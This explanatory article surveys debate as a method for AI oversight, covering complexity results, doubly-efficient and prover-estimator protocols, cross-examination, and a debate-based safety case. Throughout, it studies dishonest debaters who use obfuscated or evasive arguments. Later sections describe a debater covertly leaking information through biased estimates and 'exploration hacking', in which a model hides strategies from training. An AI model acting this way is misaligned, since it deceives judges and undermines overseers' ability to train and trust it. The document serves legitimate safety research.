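No protocol could do much better. A judge that reads *k* bits, deciding where to look next after each one, can reach fewer than 2*ᵏ* different places across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* of them. Letting the judge choose at random where to look, and accepting an error rate of up to one third, would save at most about three bits.

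The paper's conclusion that a million-bit input needs only around 20 readings, however complex the problem, is slightly optimistic, because the formula depends on the number of gates and not on the length of the input. A computation with a trillion gates would take about 43 readings. Even so, making the computation a million times larger adds only 20 bits to what the judge reads.

### What a perfect debate could decide

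A judge working alone can solve only the problems it can work through in a reasonable time. If someone proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems that are hard to solve but quick to check, such as a large jigsaw puzzle. With two perfect debaters, the judge can decide problems that would take it longer than the age of the universe to work through alone, as long as they require only modest working memory.

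Irving and colleagues state this precisely by replacing the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Questions that *H* can answer directly form the complexity class P. Questions for which *H* can check a proposed solution form NP. In a debate about question *q*, the proposer and critic take turns making statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the proposer should win if

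∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and marks the proposer's turns, because the proposer needs only one statement that works. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and marks the critic's turns, because the proposer's case must hold against every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates with perfect play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

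One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. Another is simulating a physical process for 2ⁿ steps, where *n* halvings narrow the dispute to a single step. The judge has to read some of the intermediate states, so the memory limit is needed to keep each one short enough.

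Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that debate is just as powerful when the judge reads only a few bits. After an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out every step of the judge's own reasoning about it, and the critic names a step that is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. For any problem that debate can decide in polynomial time, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

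These results describe what perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could achieve, not what trained models will achieve. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the example with 10³⁰ numbers, the judge's work is easy, but the honest critic has to know the true counts to choose the right half. If the critic can find them only by testing every number, it will lose in practice to a proposer who makes up plausible figures.

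### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates in which the honest debater and the judge each need only a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to solve it and win the debate. The number of human judgments does not grow with *T*.

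The theory assumes that everyone knows the procedure for solving the problem and that some steps call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. It represents these judgments by an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The debaters predict what people would say, while the judge asks actual people, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes a full record of the procedure's steps. The critic names one step in the record and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, consulting a person if the step requires it. An honest critic can find an error by carrying out the procedure and comparing its own results with the record. This protocol formally relies on cross-examination. A version based on halving avoids this, but the judge's work then grows with the amount of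 memory the procedure uses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. A single misplaced comma can be expensive, but having an expert read every draft during training would cost too much. With their protocol, a person would read a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was, because the critic would point to the disputed passage.

People often disagree about a judgment, so a second protocol treats each judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. The proposer estimates the probability of each answer, and the critic can stop the debate at any estimate it thinks is wrong. Suppose the models are reviewing research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students and have been told to leave out studies with clear flaws. The proposer leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If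 the critic challenges that estimate, the judge asks a sample of people. The proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the critic wins. The judge does not have to assess the rest of the review.

Small errors can add up in this protocol. If a proposer shifts each of a million probabilities by one part in a million, the critic can't prove any single estimate wrong without an enormous sample, but the final result may be far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is stable, meaning that if every probability changes by at most *δ*, the probability of the final outcome changes by less than *Kδ*, where *K* is a fixed number. The average of many yes-or-no answers is stable, but whether the number of yes answers is odd is not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

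The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² but not with *T*, though it can still be large. In the published protocol, the judge takes 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For a very stable procedure with *K* = 1, this comes to about 20 million judgments of a single step. The researchers chose these constants for the proof, not as a recommendation, and the version they checked by computer uses different ones. The result shows that the number of human judgments stays fixed as tasks get longer, but it doesn't show that the number is practical.

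The guarantees also require an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. These protocols do not cover cases where a model reaches a correct conclusion by a route that has no written justification of manageable length. The debaters must predict human judgments accurately, and those judgments must be good enough to lead to the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both the debaters' accuracy and the judges' errors as open problems.

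Such guarantees may not require a critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to competing debaters because some central theorems about verifying a single prover's work fail when a computation depends on a black box. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols with one prover for such computations.

### Where narrowing breaks down

Narrowing a dispute simplifies the judge's question by removing surrounding material that the judge sometimes needs. Barnes and colleagues found that even the simple phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean several things depending on the surrounding argument, and 250 characters left little room to explain which. Their judges therefore received the earlier rounds along with the last one, which restored some context but gave them more to read.

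The formal protocols avoid the problem by assuming that each step depends on a small part of the record, which the critic can point out. A logic gate's output depends on two bits, but a contract clause may depend on definitions twenty pages earlier, on another clause that overrides it, and on the purpose of the whole agreement. If the critic has to show the judge all of this, the final question is not much narrower than the original one.

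Halving also requires that the debaters can describe the midpoint exactly. The state of a short computation is a list of values, but an argument about economic policy has no obvious equivalent at its halfway point. If the proposer can describe the midpoint only loosely, the critic may be unable to show that either half is wrong, because the description can fit both. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would come close to the theoretical efficiency.

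The critic must also be able to tell which half contains the error. In doubly-efficient debate, it can do so by carrying out the procedure itself, but many arguments do not follow a procedure that anyone could rerun. Suppose a computation of 1,024 steps contains one wrong step, and at each halving the critic picks the half containing it 90% of the time. Its chance of reaching the wrong step after ten halvings is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One wrong choice is enough to lose, because every step still in dispute is then sound, and the judge will find no error in the last one.

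A critic that knows only that the final answer is wrong has to guess each time, so it has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the error. Seeing every step written out would not improve its chances, because it would still have to name a single step.

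## Cross-examination and ambiguous claims

A critic can narrow a dispute to the right claim and still lose, because the proposer may change what the claim means. Suppose the proposer argues that X is true and X implies Y, so Y is true. X has two readings, one that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. If the critic attacks X, the proposer says it meant the first reading. If the critic attacks the step from X to Y, the proposer says it meant the second. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

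Barnes and colleagues ran into ambiguous claims especially once their rules made debaters narrow the dispute. A narrowed debate is about either a claim X or the step from X to Y. The judge mostly sees the proposer defend one of these, and may not notice that the other needs a different reading. The judge can't rule against every debater who makes an ambiguous claim, because the length limit forces honest debaters to leave some readings open too.

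If a claim has only two readings, the critic can ask which one the proposer meant. Ambiguity is harder to resolve when the claim uses a concept that would take more text to define than the judge can read. Every clarification then leaves at least two readings, and the proposer can choose between them after seeing the critic's objection.

### The iceberg's displacement

One physics debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

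Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. The floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, so it takes up 900 cubic centimetres below the waterline, of which 700 might be ice and 200 air. When the air escapes and water fills the cavity, the ice sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are below the waterline.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
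|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 700 | 900 | Yes | Not necessarily, since the ice may replace air |
| Ice and air | 900 | 900 | No | Yes |

The argument works only if a single reading has a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither reading does. The critic could tell the judge that the proposer needs total displacement to increase but has defended only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly simple concept.

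The critic can instead ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice. Its best objection depends on the answer:

- **Only the ice.** The critic accepts that this volume increases and attacks the inference. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, which the proposer has not claimed.
- **Ice and air.** The critic attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more water. The air does not sink with the ice. It escapes, and the total displacement stays the same.
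- **Neither, or no answer.** The critic rewords the question to deal with the proposer's complaint, perhaps by adding a reading based on weight. If the proposer still avoids answering, the critic quotes the exchange to show that it is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues hoped, but did not show, that this would be enough.

### Questioning an earlier copy

A proposer that knows which part of its argument is under attack can tailor its answer to the attack. The 2019 rules therefore let a debater question a copy of its opponent from just after the opponent made the disputed claim. The copy knows nothing about the later debate. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long, and a debater can quote them in place of an argument. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

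Such copies are easy to make with language models, because a developer can query the same model with earlier messages removed from its context (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024).

Suppose copies of the proposer always answer that "displacement" means only the ice. The critic attacks the inference, and if the proposer then says it meant ice and air, the critic quotes a copy's answer. If the copies disagree, the critic can quote the conflicting answers. The proposer must either commit to a reading, which exposes the flaw, or contradict itself. An honest proposer should be able to commit safely, because its whole argument holds on the reading it intended.

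Some contradictions appear only occasionally, so the rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If a copy gives one answer 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time, ten attempts will produce both answers about 89% of the time.

Debaters can also use these questions to find out early on which claims they both accept.

### What cross-examination adds in theory

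Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends what perfect debaters can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger.

The gain comes from removing a limit on halving, which is that the judge must read the state of the computation at each midpoint. If each state is a list of a billion bits, the proposer can give the judge only a summary of the midpoint, and a vast number of exact states may fit it. Some may follow from the start of the computation and others lead to the false result, but none does both. On the first halving, the critic can still ask for one bit that tells the two possibilities apart. After a few halvings, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are also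 summaries, and no manageable number of questions will show which half contains the error.

The critic can ask a copy of the proposer, taken from the start of the debate, for any bit of any state of the computation. The copy has to answer with no access to the later debate. Its answers to all such questions would form a complete record of the computation, though nobody has to write it down. If the final result is wrong, the record contains a wrong step, and the critic can steer the debate to that step. If the proposer then changes one of the bits involved, the critic quotes the copy's conflicting answer.

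To find the wrong step, the critic must already know what the copies would answer, because it cannot ask about every bit. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because both debaters are copies of one model and each knows everything the other knows. When the proposer has no fixed answer, the critic is supposed to know how likely each answer is.

One reader doubted this assumption, arguing that two identical players with separate puzzles would work independently, so neither would know how far the other had got. Someone replied in the same discussion that the debaters would share internal computation as well as trained weights, for instance as two outputs of one network, but acknowledged considerable uncertainty about such details.

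Even if the assumption holds, training may be unstable. A dishonest proposer does best when its copies agree with one another but the critic, which is also a copy, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates must make the same move or lose. Any method that lets teammates coordinate also lets their opponents predict the move. The researchers think the game has no equilibrium, so training would have no stable pair of strategies to settle on.

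Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the judge and both debaters question copies of either debater. They also use copies to draw random numbers in their protocol for uncertain human judgments. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. The debaters then add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.3. Neither copy sees the other's number, so a dishonest debater cannot control the result. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use "cross-examination" for the protocol in which the critic names a single step as wrong.

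### Substitutes for copying people

Researchers cannot copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. In the first, backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms how they will answer, and the questioner can then choose different moves. If a debate finishes without backtracking, both debaters must have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use. This has the same effect as committing to those answers in advance.

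Backtracking depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep restarting the debate. The debaters also have to tell each other what they know, or unexpected answers will keep interrupting them. In theory, such a debate could take exponentially long.

The second method, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. Suppose Ann suspects that her opponent, Ben, has changed what he means by an earlier claim. Ben's partner reads the debate up to that claim, including any notes Ben made about his meaning, and answers the same question as Ben. Ann's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins.

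Readers found several problems with this. A random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose gains by issuing a challenge even if it suspects nothing. Another reader suggested asking yes-or-no questions and giving the challenger the win if the two partners disagree. But a critic could then ask a question so obscure that two honest partners might well answer differently, and a dishonest team could agree to always answer "yes".

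### Experiments in which one model questions another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tested whether questioning exposes factual errors in *LM vs LM*. One model (the examinee) made a claim. Another (the examiner) asked questions about it for up to five turns, then ruled the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage but answered "Hymenaeus" when asked who the god of marriage was, and the examiner rejected the claim.

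The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure of a claim it had just made caught only 18–23% of its false claims. When GPT-3 also acted as the examiner, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three examinations, it caught 71–78%. Of the claims it rejected, 79–83% were false. Together with GPT-3's accuracy on each set, these figures imply that it rejected about 5% of correct claims on two sets and about 20% on the other two.

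Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to follow-up questions, because GPT-3's F1 score for detecting false claims fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on one set without them. But the 78.0 came from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. If the 68.3 also came from a single examination, most of the improvement on that set came from voting.

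The examinee in this experiment saw the earlier questions and answers, which could have helped it stay consistent. It also had no reward for defending a false claim. The experiment shows that questioning can reveal mistakes a model makes by accident, but it is weaker evidence about a proposer trained to win. The models are also several generations old.

Later work has tried to improve the cross-examination questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses examples from a test for social bias. One describes a charity dinner where a Jewish guest is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and asks who is giving. The model, Flan-UL2, chose the Sikh guest. The paper's system broke the question and the model's explanation into simple statements, looked for links between them, and produced the question "Is donating items giving?" The model would have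 to answer "no" to be consistent with its choice.

Three people rated each follow-up question. The best version of the combined system made two attempts at a follow-up for each of 20 starting questions, and 45.0% of these 40 attempts received the top rating from at least two raters. The best version that used only a language model made three attempts per starting question, and 38.3% of its 60 attempts did. Some attempts produced no usable question or expected answer, 30.0% for the combined system and 6.7% for the language model alone. Excluding them widens the difference, with top ratings for 64% and 41% of the remaining attempts. The comparison is imprecise because there were so few questions, and it measures whether a question could reveal a contradiction, not how often one did.

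In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the argumentation scheme behind another model's moral argument, usually from a list of thirteen, and writes critical questions for that scheme. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) applies questioning to translations, summaries and clinical notes, and compares the mismatches it finds in translations and summaries with human-labelled errors. No published experiment seems to have tested the 2019 mechanism with language models that are rewarded for winning and copies of them that cannot see the later debate.

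### Evasive answers

A proposer might try to give answers too vague to contradict. Barnes and colleagues reply that it still needs specific claims to make its case. The critic can ask a copy of the proposer whether a claim is true. If the copy says the claim is "framed in the wrong way", the critic can quote that answer when the proposer later relies on the claim. The copy doesn't know which claims the proposer will need, so avoiding every question would leave the proposer with little to argue from. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

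Penalising every evasive answer would create a different problem, because critics can ask questions that have no fair answer. For example, an honest proposer who calculated the iceberg's displacement from its weight should reject a choice between "ice" and "ice and air". Courts face a similar difficulty. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which studies real trial cross-examinations as conversations between people with conflicting goals, notes that American federal rules largely confine questions to the witness's earlier testimony and credibility. Debates may also need limits on questions, or at least a judge who reads the questions as carefully as the answers.

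### Honest inconsistency and selective quotation

Language models generate text partly at random, so honest copies of the same model will sometimes disagree. Suppose an honest proposer gives a stray answer 5% of the time. If the critic asks the same question ten times, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one stray answer, and the rules let it show the judge only that one. The critic can therefore make an honest proposer look dishonest with the same repeated questioning it needs to catch a dishonest one.

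Showing the judge all ten answers would help it distinguish one stray answer from an even split. The judge could also question copies itself, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol allows. Neither remedy works if the critic's wording produces the inconsistency. *Who Flips?* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after reading a short argument for a wrong one, written by itself or by another model. A critic could put a similar argument into its question and quote the resulting answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tests reasoning models with eight kinds of pressure, including "Are you sure?", an appeal to majority opinion and a claim of expertise. Questioning a fresh copy each time keeps such pressure from building up, but a single leading question may be enough to change the answer.

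A debater can mislead the judge by choosing selectively among statements that the rules allow. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that tries to win while also revealing something about an unrelated question. They use the protocol for uncertain human judgments, in which the judge tolerates small errors in the proposer's probability estimates. Even for a very stable procedure (*K* = 1), the estimate may differ from the judge's sample by up to 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A debater can therefore shift every estimate slightly in a chosen direction with little risk of losing. The information this reveals grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, but this gives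 the judge more work and limits only the form of disclosure they studied.

### Consistent mistakes

Cross-examination exposes fewer contradictions when a proposer sincerely believes something false and gives the same answer every time. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that the examinee had given at least one other wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. They suggest that the examinee may hold a consistent set of false beliefs.

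In principle, the critic can attack a false claim directly, even if the proposer defends it consistently. But a critic that is a copy of the proposer will probably share the mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that different models rarely share the errors they make consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A critic built on a different model would therefore have a better chance of noticing the mistake, but it would have more trouble predicting the proposer's answers, which the theory of cross-examination requires it to do.

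## Flaws that the critic knows of but cannot locate

A critic sometimes has strong evidence that an answer is wrong but no idea which part of the argument for it is false. Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The critic runs a standard test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. For some numbers of this size, nobody knows a practical way to find them. The proposer divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two primes, exactly one of these 100 subclaims is false. If the critic has no reason to suspect one range more than another, it can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

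Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this an obfuscated argument. A few false steps make the argument invalid, and both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong. But neither knows where the false steps are, and the argument is too long to search for them.

Barnes and Christiano give a similar example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, but they doubt that it would defeat debate in practice, because the critic might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist, so failing to find one proves little. The arguments that worried them came from their physics debates, where they found they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. These arguments looked much like honest ones.

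### How to build an obfuscated argument

The proposer starts with a wrong answer and picks a related statement, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false. It then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, the answer is right. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it is not. The critic cannot tell which claim to attack without finding out whether A is true.

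The proposer can defend each of the two claims in the same way, using a new statement that could equally well be true or false. That gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, and still only one is false. In a physics debate, the statements also have to sound like ones an honest expert would use.

Cross-examination doesn't help, because the proposer can commit to a clear meaning for every claim and still not know which one is false. Writing out the whole argument would help, as in doubly-efficient debate, but this is not always possible. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, a computation that is short for a model can become far too long when written in steps people can check. The debaters then have to explore it one branch at a time.

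### Why the judge cannot rely on a simple rule

Suppose the judge accepts every argument that the critic fails to refute. The false argument with 100 subclaims then wins 99% of the time. If an honest argument for the right answer is harder to present and wins only 95% of the time, the model gets more reward for giving the wrong answer.

A critic's failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence that a long argument is sound. If half of all long arguments contain a false step and the critic finds only 1% of these steps, an argument in which it finds no flaw still has an almost 50% chance of containing one.

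Rejecting every long argument would punish honest proposers, because many true conclusions also depend on long chains of steps. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments, one of which had reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim. A critic could defeat any such argument by insisting that one of its steps was probably wrong, without saying which. Kenton and colleagues' instruction to point to the riskiest part helps only if some part is riskier than the rest.

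The judge could check steps at random, but with 100 steps and one flaw, it would have to check 90 to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano therefore lowered their hopes for debate. They argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which are those with a written proof that the judge can check in polynomial time with the help of random choices. With perfect debaters, the judge could have trusted conclusions in PSPACE, or in NEXP if cross-examination were allowed.

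### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, no longer requires the critic to name a flaw. The critic, called the estimator, instead gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and the proposer has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. Three other researchers later found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The corrected protocol appears in the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It works as follows:

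1. The proposer states whether the main claim is true, and the critic estimates the probability that it is. A computer draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and the proposer earns a small opening payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic estimates the probabilities of the subclaims. It can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
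4. The new estimates imply a probability for the claim, which may differ from the critic's earlier estimate. The proposer earns a consistency payment equal to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses that amount if it predicted the opposite direction.
5. The proposer picks a subclaim whose estimate it wants to challenge, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
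6. Once a claim is simple enough, the judge rules on it directly. The proposer gains or loses the difference between the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and the critic's estimate, again depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly.

The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. Later payments carry more weight, with each weighted *ρ* times as heavily as the one before. The developer sets *ρ* in advance. With *ρ* = 4 and a single split, the opening payment has a weight of 1/16, the consistency payment 1/4 and the final payment 1.

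The table shows what the proposer earns on average from each of two arguments under these weights. One depends on all 100 of its subclaims. The other concludes that most studies of a drug find it effective, because 200 out of 300 sound studies do. An honest proposer is assumed to know which subclaims are true.

| Proposer's argument | Critic's estimates | Opening | Consistency | Final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
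| False, needs all 100 subclaims | Conclusion 0%, each subclaim 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, majority of studies | All honest | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| True, majority of studies | Conclusion 0%, studies honest | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True, majority of studies | Conclusion 0%, each supporting study 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True, needs all 100 subclaims | Conclusion 0%, each subclaim 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

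In the top row, the critic knows that one subclaim is false but not which, so it gives each a 99% chance of being true. The proposer doesn't know which one is false either. If it picks a subclaim and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says the estimate is too high.

The next three rows show why the critic should be honest about a true claim. If it says the conclusion is false but gives honest estimates for the studies, these contradict each other and the proposer collects the consistency payment. To avoid this, the critic must also cast doubt on the studies. At least 50 of the 200 supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the critic must give them an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. The proposer then picks one of these studies and the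 judge confirms that it is sound. The critic loses 0.25 with either lie, compared with 0.0625 if it is honest.

### Estimates that the proposer cannot improve on

The critic's estimates need to be computationally indistinguishable from the truth, which means that the proposer, with the computing power it has, cannot on average tell apart answers drawn from the estimates and the true answers. The estimates can meet this requirement without being close to the truth.

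Suppose the proposer notices that 80% of the flaws in its arguments fall in the first 50 subclaims. Each of those subclaims has a 1.6% chance of being false, and each of the last 50 has a 0.4% chance. If the critic still gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true, the proposer can pick one of the last 50, say the estimate is too low, and gain 0.006 on average. The critic removes this advantage by changing its estimates to 98.4% for the first 50 and 99.6% for the last 50. It still can't locate the flaw, but it now knows as much about where the flaw is likely to be as the proposer does.

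The proof builds the critic's strategy from corrections like this one. Whenever the proposer can tell the critic's answers from the true ones, the critic adjusts its estimates, and it needs only a limited number of adjustments. An honest proposer with a stable argument can count on an average reward of 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. If a proposer answers only a share *s* of questions correctly, the critic can limit its average reward to about *s*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>. With the weights in the table, a proposer that is right 70% of the time would earn about 0.044 instead of 0.0625.

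There are two practical difficulties. First, the bound on the critic's computation includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to split claims into a few subclaims at a time and use more rounds. Second, each correction in the proof uses the true answers, which the critic does not have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a suitable critic exists and does not need much more computation than the proposer, but they do not show that training will find it.

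The critic must also have access to the same knowledge as the proposer. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving said that this is a reasonable assumption if the two are copies of one model and the critic can see the proposer's reasoning or context. A stronger or very different proposer might be able to steer an argument in ways the critic could not defend against.

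### Stability and its price

In the bottom row of the table, the conclusion is true but the critic does best by lying. It gives the same estimates it would give for the obfuscated argument, and the proposer earns only 0.01, compared with 0.0625 with an honest critic. The protocol allows this because the argument is not stable enough for the chosen weights.

As in doubly-efficient debate, stability means that small errors have a limited effect on the result. Here, an argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim has probability at most *ε* of being changed from its true value. For the 200 supporting studies, *ρ* is 4, so if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 40%, however the errors are correlated. For the argument that needs all 100 subclaims, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in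 each can make the conclusion certain to be false.

The developer could set *ρ* to 100 to accommodate this argument, but an honest proposer's guaranteed reward would then fall to 1/10,000. Training would have to detect a very small difference between honest and dishonest play, and the difference would shrink by a factor of 100 with each additional split.

This requirement can make true answers lose, but it does not help false ones win, because an honest critic can still keep a dishonest proposer's reward low when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

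### Testing a random subclaim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which the critic gives no probabilities. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true, and all parties agree beforehand how those answers determine the conclusion. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until the judge checks a claim directly.

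Suppose the proposer claims that 50 out of 99 papers support its conclusion. A single mistaken paper would remove the majority, so the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. If the proposer instead claims that 200 out of 300 papers support the conclusion, the critic picks one of the 200 at random. If there is really no majority, at least 50 of the 200 are wrong, so the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking a wrong one.

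For other kinds of argument, the critic decides how to sample by giving each subclaim a weight. Every set of errors that could change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the critic chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest overall total. That total, called the fractional block sensitivity, is the same *ρ* as in the stability condition. In the study example, each of the 200 studies gets a weight of 1/50, for a total of 4. If the critic picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, it has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

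With *d* splits, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three splits, that minimum is 1 in 64, and 300 separate debates would catch a false answer about 99% of the time. Checking everything could require examining 300³, or 27 million, claims.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, partly because it holds in the worst case, meaning for every individual question. The guarantee of prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions, so a model could do well overall while getting away with false answers to a few important ones.

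Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters: each does best by being honest, whatever the other does. An honest proposer with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and no dishonest strategy can lower the critic's chance of catching a false answer below 1/*ρᵈ*. In prover-estimator debate, the critic's best estimates depend on how the proposer plays, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each proposer update during training. In the new protocol, the critic only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, even if it knows less than the proposer about whether they are true.

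Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because no other protocol could do much better on the argument at hand, not just on the hardest arguments of its kind. If the critic and judge look up too few human judgments, some set of errors will exist that changes the conclusion but would probably escape them. In the example with three splits, they would need to look up at least 52 judgments between them to be right at least 90% of the time.

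This limit assumes that the debaters cannot inspect how people reach their judgments, and it applies only to debates that break a claim down into this kind of tree.

The obvious drawback of the sensitivity rule is that it rejects a proof that depends on 100 steps even if the critic is skilled enough to find an error in any of them. In a reply to the 2025 post, Barnes said she would like a protocol that rejects such arguments only when the debaters would be unable to find a flaw if there were one. Li and colleagues leave open whether the critic's own knowledge could extend the method.

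The theory also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about the simplest claims. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims of this kind, an honest proposer would lose about three of the 300 debates and a dishonest one about eight, so a developer could no longer treat a single loss as proof that the answer was false.

### What a debate-based safety case assumes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has outlined how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) imagines a company using a model for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works on research tasks in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. The developer has to defend four claims:

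- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
- When they play those strategies, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from rising once the company is using the model.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The claim about wrong answers depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. UK AISI had prover-estimator debate in mind and acknowledged that it requires stable arguments. The October protocol would support the claim better because its guarantee covers every question.

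It gives less support to the claim about training, because a model could deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a critic might conceal a good objection from people by never raising it. UK AISI suggests several ways to look for exploration hacking but says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

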